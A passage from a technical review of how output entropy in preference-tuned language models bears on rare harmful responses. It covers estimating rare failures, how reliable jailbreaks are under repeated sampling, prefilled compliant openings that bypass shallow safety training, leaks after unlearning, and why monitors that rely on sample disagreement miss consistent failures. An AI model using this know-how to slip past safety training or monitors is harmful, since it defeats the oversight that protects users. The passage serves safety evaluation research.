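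It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the test, was too low in 72%. The middle of a distribution can be a poor guide to its extremes, so the table of barriers above may also be inaccurate, because it calculates the failure rates of unusually easy requests from a mean and a spread. The two curves have different shapes, so the error needn't be the same.

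Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with complete sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used only substances for which no prompt in a set of 100 reached a failure probability of one half. Forecasts based on these sets were right 75% of the time about whether a larger set would contain a prompt above one half.

Another experiment used questions with two possible answers, one of them a misaligned action such as seeking power, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Lowering the temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely, so it wouldn't change how many system prompts favour the misaligned one.

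The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and people who adapt their wording to the model would break that assumption. The results can also change with the choice of test set, because only ten scores determine the line.

### Rare failures at zero entropy

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, remove the random draws altogether. Their models use greedy decoding, so output entropy is zero and p(x) is either 0 or 1 on every prompt. The quantity they estimate is

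$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x) = t\big],$$

the chance that a random input x makes the model M output a chosen token t. All the randomness is in the choice of input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If t were a harmful output, this would be case A at an extreme: perhaps one prompt in a billion would fail, and it would fail every time.

They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and input type, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often the model produced each token, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods had to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the tokens even once.

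The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different distribution, $\mathcal{D}'$, under which the rare output is more common, and then correct for the change by weighting each input:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x)=t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}'}\left[\frac{\mathcal{D}(x)}{\mathcal{D}'(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. This method estimates how rare failing prompts are. Angell and colleagues use the same technique to estimate how rarely a single prompt fails. They keep the prompt fixed, draw responses from an altered, less safe copy of the model, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to give it.

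Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't require finding a failing input. These methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimate how often those values would fall in the region that produces t. They were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling, and they could be useful when a search is very unlikely to find a failing input.

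The target tokens were arbitrary, and a developer could easily block a single unwanted token, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real model does harm. It does show that a rare output can still occur after all randomness is removed from the responses, if some input triggers it. Wu and Hilton worry that such inputs can become common after training, either because people search for them or because the model is used in new conditions.

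Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, again use greedy decoding, single tokens and models with one to four layers. Their method breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones that are easier to estimate. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. The older method may suit a developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a failing prompt.

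## How certain harmful responses are under jailbreaks

At ordinary sampling temperatures, a jailbreak that worked once may fail on the next try. But preference tuning makes responses less varied, which suggests that a successful jailbreak might make the model assign high probability to a harmful response and give nearly the same one on every try.

### What would establish the claim

The claim requires that the model comply nearly every time and that its harmful responses have nearly the same content. A model could meet only the first condition if it answered a disguised request on every draw but gave a different harmful answer each time. Then p(x) would be one, but output entropy would be high.

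Testing whether responses have the same content requires measuring entropy over their meanings rather than their wording. Experimenters can estimate this by grouping responses that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups.

To measure p(x), testers have to send the successful prompt again many times. The chance that k independent draws are all harmful is $p(x)^k$:

| Failure probability | 2 draws all harmful | 10 draws all harmful | 16 draws all harmful |
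|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 19% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 85% |

Getting 59 harmful responses in a row would show with 95% confidence that p(x) is above 0.95. A single harmful response shows much less, because testers searching for jailbreaks keep whichever prompts happened to work. Suppose 100 prompts always produce a harmful response and another 900 do so 10% of the time. Trying each prompt once would produce about 190 harmful responses, 90 of them from the second group. If testers sent those 190 prompts again, only about 109 of them, or 57%, would produce a harmful response.

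Changing the temperature is a weaker check. Under the two-response formula, a prompt that fails 99% of the time at temperature 1 still fails 91% of the time at temperature 2, so near-certainty should persist under moderate changes. But a p(x) of exactly one half doesn't change with temperature either, so a stable failure rate doesn't by itself show near-certainty.

### Low entropy and attack success

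*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the claim. It studies systems that generate several candidate responses and use a reward model to choose the best, a method called *best-of-N*. On jailbreak versions of AdvBench requests, attacks succeeded more often when the candidates had lower entropy, in all four models analysed. The last three columns give the success rate with 2, 8 and 16 candidates.

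| Model | Correlation of entropy with success | Average fall in entropy in successful attacks | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.84 | 5.1% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.72 | 3.9% | 35.7% | 46.5% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.68 | 2.2% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.61 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

Extra candidates gave little or no protection, as we would expect if all the candidates were harmful. If the reward model always picked a safe candidate when there was one, an attack success rate of 93.6% with 16 candidates would require a typical p(x) above 0.99. But if the reward model's scores were unrelated to harm, the success rate would be the same with any number of candidates, whatever p(x) was.

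Nahin and colleagues also tried two reward models trained to penalize harmful text. With eight candidates, jailbreak success on Llama fell from 46.5% to 27.0% using one reward model and 30.1% using the other. A reward model can change the result only if the candidates differ, so some of the prompts that worked on Llama probably drew safe responses too. On Qwen3 and Mistral, success stayed at 97% or higher, which is consistent with a p(x) near one. However, the study counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, a rule that Nguyen and colleagues found can greatly overstate harm.

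A more basic problem with the correlations is that Nahin and colleagues selected their prompts both for low entropy and for responses that began by agreeing to help. That selection could make entropy fall as success rises even if neither affects the other. A comparison method that didn't target entropy left it roughly constant and succeeded just as often on Qwen3 (99.6%) and Mistral (97.3%), but did worse on Gemma (74.9%). High attack success therefore doesn't require unusually low entropy, at least on the two weaker models.

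The drops in entropy are also too small to show a collapse onto one response. The study computes entropy over the pooled words of all the candidate responses, so it measures variety within each response as well as between them. For example, eight candidates of 100 words each, with no word repeated within a candidate, would have a pooled entropy of 9.6 bits if they shared no words and 6.6 bits, or 31% less, if they were identical. A drop of 2% to 5% is small compared with 31%, unless the candidates were already very similar at the start. The drop could even come from replacing a mix of refusals and answers with answers alone, since a mix tends to use more varied words.

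Nahin and colleagues' results indicate that prompts selected for low entropy and compliance can succeed very often, and that drawing more candidates may not help. Their conclusion that lower diversity consistently makes harmful outputs more likely is broader than these results support.

### Committing to a topic before the first token

Post-trained models seem able to settle the content of a response before they begin it. *From Simulation to Enaction* compared a tuned model with its base model on eight open-ended prompts, such as one that asked them to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1. For every prompt, the tuned model's most common topic appeared more often than the base model's, and the tuned model covered fewer topics in total.

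The researchers then supplied the first few words of the response, which introduced a specific topic. For all eight prompts, the tuned model's entropy per token over the rest of the response was higher when these words followed an open-ended prompt than when they followed a prompt that asked for that topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the supplied topic narrowed an open question.

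Another experiment had Llama-3.1-70B answer a prompt and then report whether someone else had written the answer's opening. When the researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the prompt with one from a prompt about a specific topic, the model wrongly reported that someone else had written the opening. The swap worked even after the answer was complete. This suggests that the model stores an intended topic while it reads the prompt and later compares its answer with that topic.

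These prompts were all harmless, so applying the result to jailbreaks is speculative. If a jailbreak changes the response the model is set to give before the first token, most samples could contain the same harmful content. If it instead produces an opening that conflicts with the response the model was set to give, entropy should rise. Commitment before the first token can therefore explain either a confident harmful response or an unusually uncertain one.

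### How far into a response safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Most refusals start with recognizable words, so training can prevent many harmful answers by making those words likely. But if a response starts by complying, the model may continue as its base model would.

Refusals and compliant responses usually begin with different words. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at pairs in which a model refused a plain request but complied with a jailbreak version of it. The two responses began with the same word in only about 10% of pairs, though they did so very often for a few jailbreak methods.

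Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared the tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B token by token on harmful requests. The KL divergence between their next-token probabilities was about 1.8 at the start of the response and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Bach and colleagues attribute the drop to early tokens receiving a stronger training signal, because they affect every later prediction.

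A falling divergence doesn't prove that safety training stopped early, because the text already written gives both models the same information about what comes next, which should make their predictions more similar. The difference also shrank during responses to harmless requests on a related measure, the number of tokens to which the base model gives more probability.

Better evidence comes from starting each response with fixed text that begins to comply with the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model then answered harmfully, before and after further training that Bach and colleagues designed to extend safety to later tokens.

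| Model | Original tuned model | After the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Three of the four original models rarely recovered from a compliant opening, but Llama-2-7B recovered most of the time. Qwen3-8B discussed safety in 145 responses, yet 136 of them were harmful, and the discussion typically came after the harmful content.

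The improvement after further training supports the first-tokens account, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The training used harmful requests and responses, and more safety training of another kind might also have helped. The training also penalized tokens that the base model favoured, which were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, with few explicitly harmful terms.

If the supplied opening counts as part of the prompt, the averages limit how many prompts can have a low p(x). If we treat each Qwen3-8B result as one random draw, the average failure probability is about 0.961. At most 8% of the prompts can then have a p(x) below one half, so nearly all are failing prompts. At most 39% can have a p(x) below 0.9, so most fail at least nine times in ten.

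These figures describe what happens after an opening that the model didn't choose. For an ordinary jailbreak, the chance of complying in the first place also matters. Let a be the chance that the response opens by complying, $h_1$ the chance of harm after such an opening, and $h_0$ the chance of harm after any other opening. Then

$$p(x) = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0.$$

If $h_1$ is 0.96, $h_0$ is zero and $a$ is one half, the failure probability is only 48%. The jailbreak would succeed slightly less than half the time, even though the model would almost always finish a harmful answer it had started. This is consistent with results from many sampled responses in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), where optimized prompts mainly made full refusals rarer and barely changed how harmful the other responses were.

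The first-tokens account also gives no reason to expect identical answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that pretrained models give more varied responses than tuned ones. If a tuned model continues a harmful answer much as its base model would, its responses could be almost certain to be harmful but still vary in content.

### How often successes repeat

Jones and colleagues found jailbreaks that work less than 1% of the time, so a prompt that succeeds once can still be very unreliable. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) examines how reliable reported successes are. It opens with a jailbreak that works in five out of ten attempts, but its main experiments measure something different.

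One study tested four jailbreak methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. It counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of method, model and judge compared. For one method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

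The drop vanished when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge, so it may not show that successful jailbreaks often fail when repeated. As they describe the test, the judge labels one fixed response ten times. A deterministic judge would give the same verdict each time, even if the model would have refused on the next draw.

The judge's randomness had a large effect. For one jailbreak method, 86% of prompts passed ten verdicts in a row with the judge at temperature 0, and 32% did at temperature 1. These figures are a reason for caution about jailbreak tests in general, but they don't measure how often the tested model would comply again.

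When Monteuuis and colleagues changed the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1, success rates moved by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. This would be expected if most prompts had a p(x) near 0 or 1, but it would also happen if success rates rose for some prompts and fell for others. The test may also have been small. They mention ten prompts and five random seeds when discussing the results, but give 1,000 prompts in an appendix. With ten prompts and five seeds, an 18-point change is only nine runs out of 50.

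Temperature 0 is also an imperfect baseline, even for commercial models. At that setting, repeated responses to harmless prompts matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Entropy in refusals, harmful answers and ordinary answers

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that models are confident when they give harmful responses. It compared the average entropy per token of safe and harmful responses in 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four tuned models. The last column of the table estimates how often a random harmful response would have higher entropy than a random safe one. This estimate is based on the study's effect sizes and assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

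| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Harmful response has higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 72% |

Harmful responses had higher average entropy than other responses in every model, though the two groups overlapped considerably. Tokens that signalled willingness to help had the highest entropy, and tokens that acknowledged harm had the lowest. Shen and colleagues think this reflects a conflict between well-practised refusals and unfamiliar harmful answers.

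A simpler explanation for the difference could be that refusals tend to follow a few stock patterns, whereas a detailed answer to almost any question can be worded in many ways. The comparison doesn't include ordinary helpful answers, which might have high entropy for the same reason.

Average entropy per token also barely reflects a model's uncertainty between refusing and complying. An even choice contributes at most 0.69 nats, or about 0.003 nats per token over a 200-token response. A model could therefore comply on every draw or on half of them and have almost the same average for its harmful responses.

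These numbers suggest that the responses are not nearly identical in wording. If the study measured entropy in nats, a 200-token answer that averages 1.16 per token has a total entropy of about 232 nats, and the exact wording of a typical answer would have a probability of around 1 in $10^{100}$. But even a 50-token refusal at 0.48 per token would typically have a probability below one in 10 billion, and differently worded refusals can mean the same thing. High token entropy therefore doesn't show whether the harmful answers vary in content.

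The first token is more informative, because the model often chooses between refusing and complying there. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that models were significantly less confident in their first token under jailbreaks than on benign prompts. The paper offers three possible reasons: the jailbreak text may divert the model's attention, safety training may still make the harmful answer less likely, or the prompt may be unlike the training data. Only the second would imply that the model was close to refusing. A low-confidence first token can also mean that the model is choosing between several compliant openings.

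Comparisons with benign prompts depend heavily on which benign prompts the researchers choose. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measured entropy at layers inside the model and found that this measure separated harmful prompts from routine requests better than from benign prompts on sensitive subjects. Some of the entropy difference between jailbreaks and ordinary requests may therefore come from their subject matter or phrasing.

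*Furina* (2026) reports that under one jailbreak method, entropy over meanings rose from 0.091 to 0.138 as the success rate rose from 8% to 24%. At those rates, most responses were presumably still refusals, and a mixture of refusals and answers has more meanings than refusals alone. Entropy could therefore rise even if all the harmful answers had the same meaning.

### The part of the claim with support

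The claim is best supported for responses that have already begun to comply. From that point, three of the four models that Bach and colleagues tested produced harmful content for at least 86% of requests. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* reports near-perfect success rates on Qwen3 and Mistral, which suggests that some complete jailbreaks are just as dependable. This evidence is weaker because the study counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases.

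Neither result shows that a typical successful jailbreak makes the model comply in nearly every sample. The claim that harmful responses are nearly identical has even less support, because the token measurements suggest that the wording varies, and none of these studies measured how much successful harmful answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

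## Interventions that lower or restore output entropy

The jailbreak studies compared entropy and harm without changing either, so they couldn't show whether a change in one causes a change in the other. Experiments that deliberately raise or lower entropy are more informative. Researchers have done both, although most of the work on lowering entropy deals with facts a model should forget, not harmful requests.

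### The case for low entropy

Low entropy helps most when a model already prefers a safe response. Under the two-response formula, a temperature of τ raises the odds of harm to the power 1/τ, so 0.5 squares them. The table shows the effect on one draw and on ten.

| Failure probability at τ = 1 | Failure probability at τ = 0.5 | At least one harmful response in ten draws, τ = 1 | The same, τ = 0.5 |
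|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 65% | 12% |
| 40% | 31% | 99% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the rarest failures by the largest factor. A service that draws a million responses to prompts in the top row would expect about 100 harmful ones at the lower temperature, down from 10,000. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that prompts like those in the top two rows are common among plain requests.

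Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued in a discussion of janus's post that models clearly lose entropy in many domains, that this is intentional, and that raising the temperature can't restore it. He doubted the wider claims about how RLHF changes behaviour because he thought they rested on selected examples or no data. The Olmo 3 results partly support him, because some of the variety those models lost was wrong answers. But even an intended loss of entropy can do harm if the response that remains is a bad one.

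Temperature acts on one token at a time, so its effect can differ from what the formula predicts. Suppose a response opens in a compliant tone 60% of the time and refuses at once the other 40%. After a compliant opening, the model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time and turns back to a refusal 40% of the time. The failure rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the most probable response is the immediate refusal. At a temperature of 0.5, both 60% probabilities rise to 69%, so the failure rate rises to 48%, whereas the formula predicts a fall to 24%. Greedy decoding fails every time, because it picks the compliant opening and then the harmful answer.

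### Lowering entropy on chosen questions

*Machine unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning had worked in models including a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The knowledge seemed to be gone from its greedy answers, but sampling recovered some of it. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%, though the true rates may be lower.

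Testing only greedy responses also understated harm. On an example request from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, each of three models gave 1,024 sampled responses that were more toxic on average than its greedy response. Low entropy should help in this situation, because the greedy response is safer than the average one.

Scholten and colleagues then added an entropy term to an existing unlearning method:

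$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell].$$

Here ℓ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over an answer. The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, so training lowers entropy on questions whose answers the model should forget. The weight $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative, which preserves variety in the answers to other questions.

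The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$, does the work of choosing which answer to favour. In these experiments it was *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which lowers the probability of the answers to forget. The entropy term contains no information about which answer is unwanted. With two possible answers, let $s = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ be the log-odds of the unwanted one. A small step of gradient descent on entropy then changes s by an amount proportional to

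$$s\,p\,(1-p),$$

which always has the same sign as s. The step moves a probability of 10% towards zero and a probability of 70% towards one.

The main experiment used Phi-1.5, a small language model, and TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. After NPO, the greedy answers scored only 0.22 for overlap with the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting point was therefore favourable, because these answers contained little of the forgotten information before entropy fell. Adding the entropy term brought the score to 0.20. As $\lambda_f$ increased, the spread of overlap scores between samples shrank towards zero, and the leaks that had appeared only under sampling disappeared.

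The intervention was also selective. With a sufficiently negative $\lambda_r$, answers to unrelated questions were more varied than after NPO alone, and general performance barely changed. Scholten and colleagues also switched to temperature zero whenever the model's average confidence over an answer passed a threshold. But if the model were that confident in a harmful answer, the switch would remove its remaining chance of a safe response.

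Preference tuning usually lowers entropy on many kinds of prompt at once, without this check on what the model favours.

### Other ways to stop leaks

Unlearning researchers have adopted the sampling test more readily than the entropy term. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses ordinary sampling as one of its methods for recovering supposedly forgotten knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested the entropy term. They drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from Llama-3.2-1B after several kinds of training, and estimated the chance of at least one leak in a given number of draws.

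| Training | Leak in 1 draw | Leak in 128 draws | Score on questions to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0.382 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.369 |
| NPO with the entropy term | 24.6% | 76.4% | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.397 |

A model never trained on the facts was scored as leaking them 17% of the time, presumably because of correct guesses and scoring errors, so the rates in the table overstate how much the models retain. The entropy term still did no better than plain NPO.

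It also seems to have done little to make the answers more consistent. If p is the chance that an answer to a given question leaks, the leak rate rises from one draw to two by the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, and the chance that two answers disagree about leaking is twice that increase. The increase was 8.7 points for NPO and 9.0 with the entropy term, so two answers would disagree about 17% and 18% of the time. This is therefore a weak test of what happens when entropy falls. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a different model and leakage measure from the original experiment, and a stronger entropy penalty might have had more effect.

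Changing top-p had a clearer effect. *Top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With a top-p of 0.2, which often leaves just one token, TOFU leaks stayed nearly constant as the number of draws grew, even at temperature 1. With a top-p of 1, leaks increased with more draws even at a temperature of 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues trace many leaks to sampling the first token of a forgotten fact, after which the model produces the rest with high confidence. Low entropy at that first token can prevent a leak, but in later tokens it helps complete one.

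RULE, the paper's own method, had the lowest leak rates in the table. It samples answers from the model, finds the ones that leak, adds them to the set of answers to forget, and trains again. This lowers the probability of leaking answers specifically and needs no entropy penalty. The comparison may favor RULE, because it picks its training examples with the same kind of automatic score that the test uses. RULE did less well on a second dataset of news articles, where its leakage score after 128 draws was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO.

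### Collapse with and without a preference

Partial model collapse, the other method with low leak rates, deliberately narrows the model's answers. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to a question, favour those that differ most from the model's original answer, finetune on the chosen one, and repeat. They prove that if training has no approximation errors and the model starts with some chance of giving a top-scoring answer, the reward converges to its maximum and stops varying. They note that the method would fail on a model that had already collapsed completely onto the unwanted answer. They didn't see this in practice, because their models' answers still varied enough to learn from.

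The preference for different answers is essential. Suppose a model has two possible answers, nothing favours either one, and the model repeatedly fits its probabilities to a sample of its own answers. Random variation eventually eliminates one of them. Each round leaves an answer's probability unchanged on average, so an answer that starts at 70% has a 70% chance of surviving. Over many such prompts, entropy falls to zero on every prompt and the average failure rate stays the same.

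Consistent refusals can also hide knowledge without removing it. When the researchers finetuned models to reply that they didn't know, the forgotten facts rarely appeared in sampled answers, but many returned when the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reduced leakage of memorized sensitive text by raising entropy (*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*). They argue that lowering one token's probability may shift that probability to a close synonym, leaving the distribution just as peaked. Their training instead evens out the scores of the leading candidates at the first few tokens of each sensitive passage. On Llama-2-7B, a score for exact memorization of the facts fell from 0.999 to 0.594, below the 0.667 scored by a model trained without those facts, while general performance hardly changed.

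That success might not hold if the model is sampled many times. If training left ten candidates equally likely, the true first token would still appear one time in ten. Zhai and colleagues can reduce this risk by also lowering the scores of the leading candidates as a group. Still, researchers have cut leakage both by raising entropy and by lowering it, and in each case the training also moved probability away from the unwanted answer.

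### Repetition settings in a small model

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, report a result on harmful requests that might seem to favour low entropy: encouraging repetition made a small model less harmful. They used a search algorithm to find good settings for Qwen3.5 0.8B on two harmful requests. Each configuration specified a temperature, two limits on which tokens the model could draw, a maximum length, a repetition penalty, and one of three system prompts asking for safe or harmless behaviour. The search covered 15 rounds of 20 configurations. It scored each one on how often five responses were harmful and how closely they matched the request.

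The configurations it found gave significantly fewer harmful responses than the default on both requests. A statistical model ranked the repetition penalty as the most important setting, and it was below 1 in all the best configurations.

A repetition penalty changes the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Values above 1 discourage the model from reusing those tokens, and values below 1 encourage reuse. It therefore controls repetition within one response. The study didn't measure variety between responses, and a model could repeat itself within every response while still giving a different response each time.

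Other parts of the setup could also have lowered the measured harm. Every configuration in the search included a system prompt asking for safe or harmless behaviour, while the default model apparently had none. The reported scores were also the ones used to choose the best configurations, and each score came from only five responses, so some of those configurations probably scored well by luck. A configuration that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of producing five harmless responses in a row.

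The repetition itself could lower measured harm for reasons that have little to do with safety. The judge counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so it might count repetitive text as harmless because the text is less useful. The rise in relevance scores may not rule this out, because the study measured relevance as similarity to the request. In some common software, the repetition penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so a value below 1 could raise the relevance score by making the model echo the request. SafeTune provides very little evidence about output entropy because it used two requests and did not test changing the penalty alone.

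### Restoring variety

If low entropy made tuned models safe, restoring variety should make them more harmful. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tried to restore variety while keeping the models safe. For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, their method, REDIPO, draws 16 responses from a tuned model and 16 from its base model. The tuned model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style. A judge then removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes weak ones. REDIPO pairs responses of similar quality and uses DPO to favour the one in each pair that is less like the other responses to the same prompt.

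Variety is the number of meaningfully different answers in ten draws, averaged over 100 ordinary prompts. The harm measurements use plain HarmBench requests. In the table, "DPO" means ordinary DPO on pairs chosen for how well they followed instructions.

| Model | Training | Different answers in ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original tuned model | 2.6 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | REDIPO | 6.0 | 2.9% |
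| OLMo-3-7B | Original tuned model | 5.6 | 10.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | REDIPO | 7.4 | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original tuned model | 5.2 | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REDIPO | 7.4 | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 3.7 | 36.7% |

REDIPO increased variety substantially in all three models without a measured increase in harm. The drop in attack success rates is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap for every model. Llama's rates are consistent with 54 successful attacks out of 240 before REDIPO and 46 after. Seven requests went from safe to unsafe, so 15 must have gone from unsafe to safe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

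Samuel and colleagues also measured variety and harm under different settings, using ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 for variety but only one greedy response per request for harm. REDIPO could have added occasional harmful responses that a greedy test would miss. The models may also have become more varied on creative prompts while staying uniform on harmful ones. The study therefore shows that variety on ordinary prompts can return without making the greedy response to harmful requests more harmful. Sampling repeatedly on the HarmBench requests would test whether sampled responses also stay as safe.

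Ordinary DPO on Llama is the clearest case so far of training that reduces variety and increases harm, and the confidence intervals for harm before and after training don't overlap. The harm appeared under greedy decoding, so DPO must have changed which responses were most likely. Rewarding responses that followed instructions better may have taught the model to comply more often, although the study didn't isolate the cause.

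Restoring variety can also make a model easier to attack. Another method, DDPO, weights each training pair by how unusual the preferred response is. On Qwen3-4B, it raised variety to 6.8 different answers out of ten, but it also raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 29.6%. REDIPO, trained on the same creative-writing prompts for the same number of steps, reached 5.9 different answers with an attack success rate of 7.5%.

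GX-Chen and colleagues restore variety by changing the rewards. Their earlier formula implies that two responses end up equally likely when

$$R(x,y_2) - R(x,y_1) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

Their method, MARA, gives uncommon good responses enough extra reward to satisfy this condition. Training then aims to make all good responses equally likely, and to stay close to the reference model on prompts with no good response. They tested it on language tasks and molecule design. The effect on safety would depend on what the reward counts as good. A harmful answer that qualified would become as likely as a refusal, and a failing prompt with no qualifying response would fail about as often as before.

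### When the consistent response is harmful

Asking again is a natural remedy for a bad response, such as dangerous advice in reply to an innocent health question. If the prompt fails 70% of the time, three tries have a 66% chance of including a safe response. If sharpening raises the failure rate to 84%, that chance falls to 40%, and at 99% it is 3%. Systems that pick the best of several candidates have the same problem, as the jailbreak results suggested.

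Failures can cluster on a few prompts at default settings. Before running their search, d'Aloisio and colleagues had four small models answer 137 harmful requests three times each. Llama 3.2 1B gave about 23 harmful responses, all to the same ten requests, an average of about 2.3 out of three tries for each.

Consistent failures also go undetected by checks that sample several responses and treat differences between them as a sign of uncertainty. With ten responses, a prompt that fails 90% of the time produces at least one safe and one harmful response 65% of the time. At a 99% failure rate, this falls to 10%, and a prompt that always fails never triggers the check.

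*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often such checks fail on tuned models' answers to factual questions. One model answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group of similar answers, whether they were right or wrong. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered this share only to 38%, in line with Christiano's remark about temperature. The share depends on how the study groups answers, and grouping them by meaning gave 79%.

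On questions where all the sampled answers fell into a single group, disagreement between samples identified wrong answers no better than chance, because the disagreement score for such questions is zero by definition. The entropy of individual tokens was still higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The problem's size varied a lot with training. On Qwen3-14B, the tuned model's answers all fell into a single group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. In another model family, the share rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised finetuning and 4.0% after DPO, but a different training recipe that included DPO reached only 0.5%. Liu didn't test harmful requests, so the share of failing prompts with the same problem is unknown.

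A monitor that judges the content of each response does not rely on disagreement between responses, and if a prompt fails on every draw, the monitor has a chance to detect the failure each time. But if the harmful responses are nearly identical, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others too.

### Failures that many users share

Low entropy also changes how failures are distributed among users. In case A, 10% of prompts always fail, while in case B every prompt fails 10% of the time. If 1,000 people send the same randomly chosen prompt, the expected number of harmful responses is 100 in both cases. In case B, the actual number will almost always be between 70 and 130. In case A, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a harmful response and a 10% chance that all 1,000 people do.

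Which case is worse depends on the kind of harm. If a single harmful response does all the damage, for example by revealing a secret that then spreads, case A is much better because it has a 90% chance of no harmful response. If damage grows faster than the number of people affected, as when many users make the same mistake at once, case A is worse.

People who want a harmful answer don't pick prompts at random, though, and they can share the ones that work. Consistent output protects most prompts, but it makes each known failing prompt more useful to these people. To get 100 harmful responses, they would need about 1,000 draws on average in case B. In case A, they would need about ten draws to find a prompt that fails, and could reuse it for the other 99 responses, for a total of about 109 draws.

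### Fewer draws and more prompts in testing

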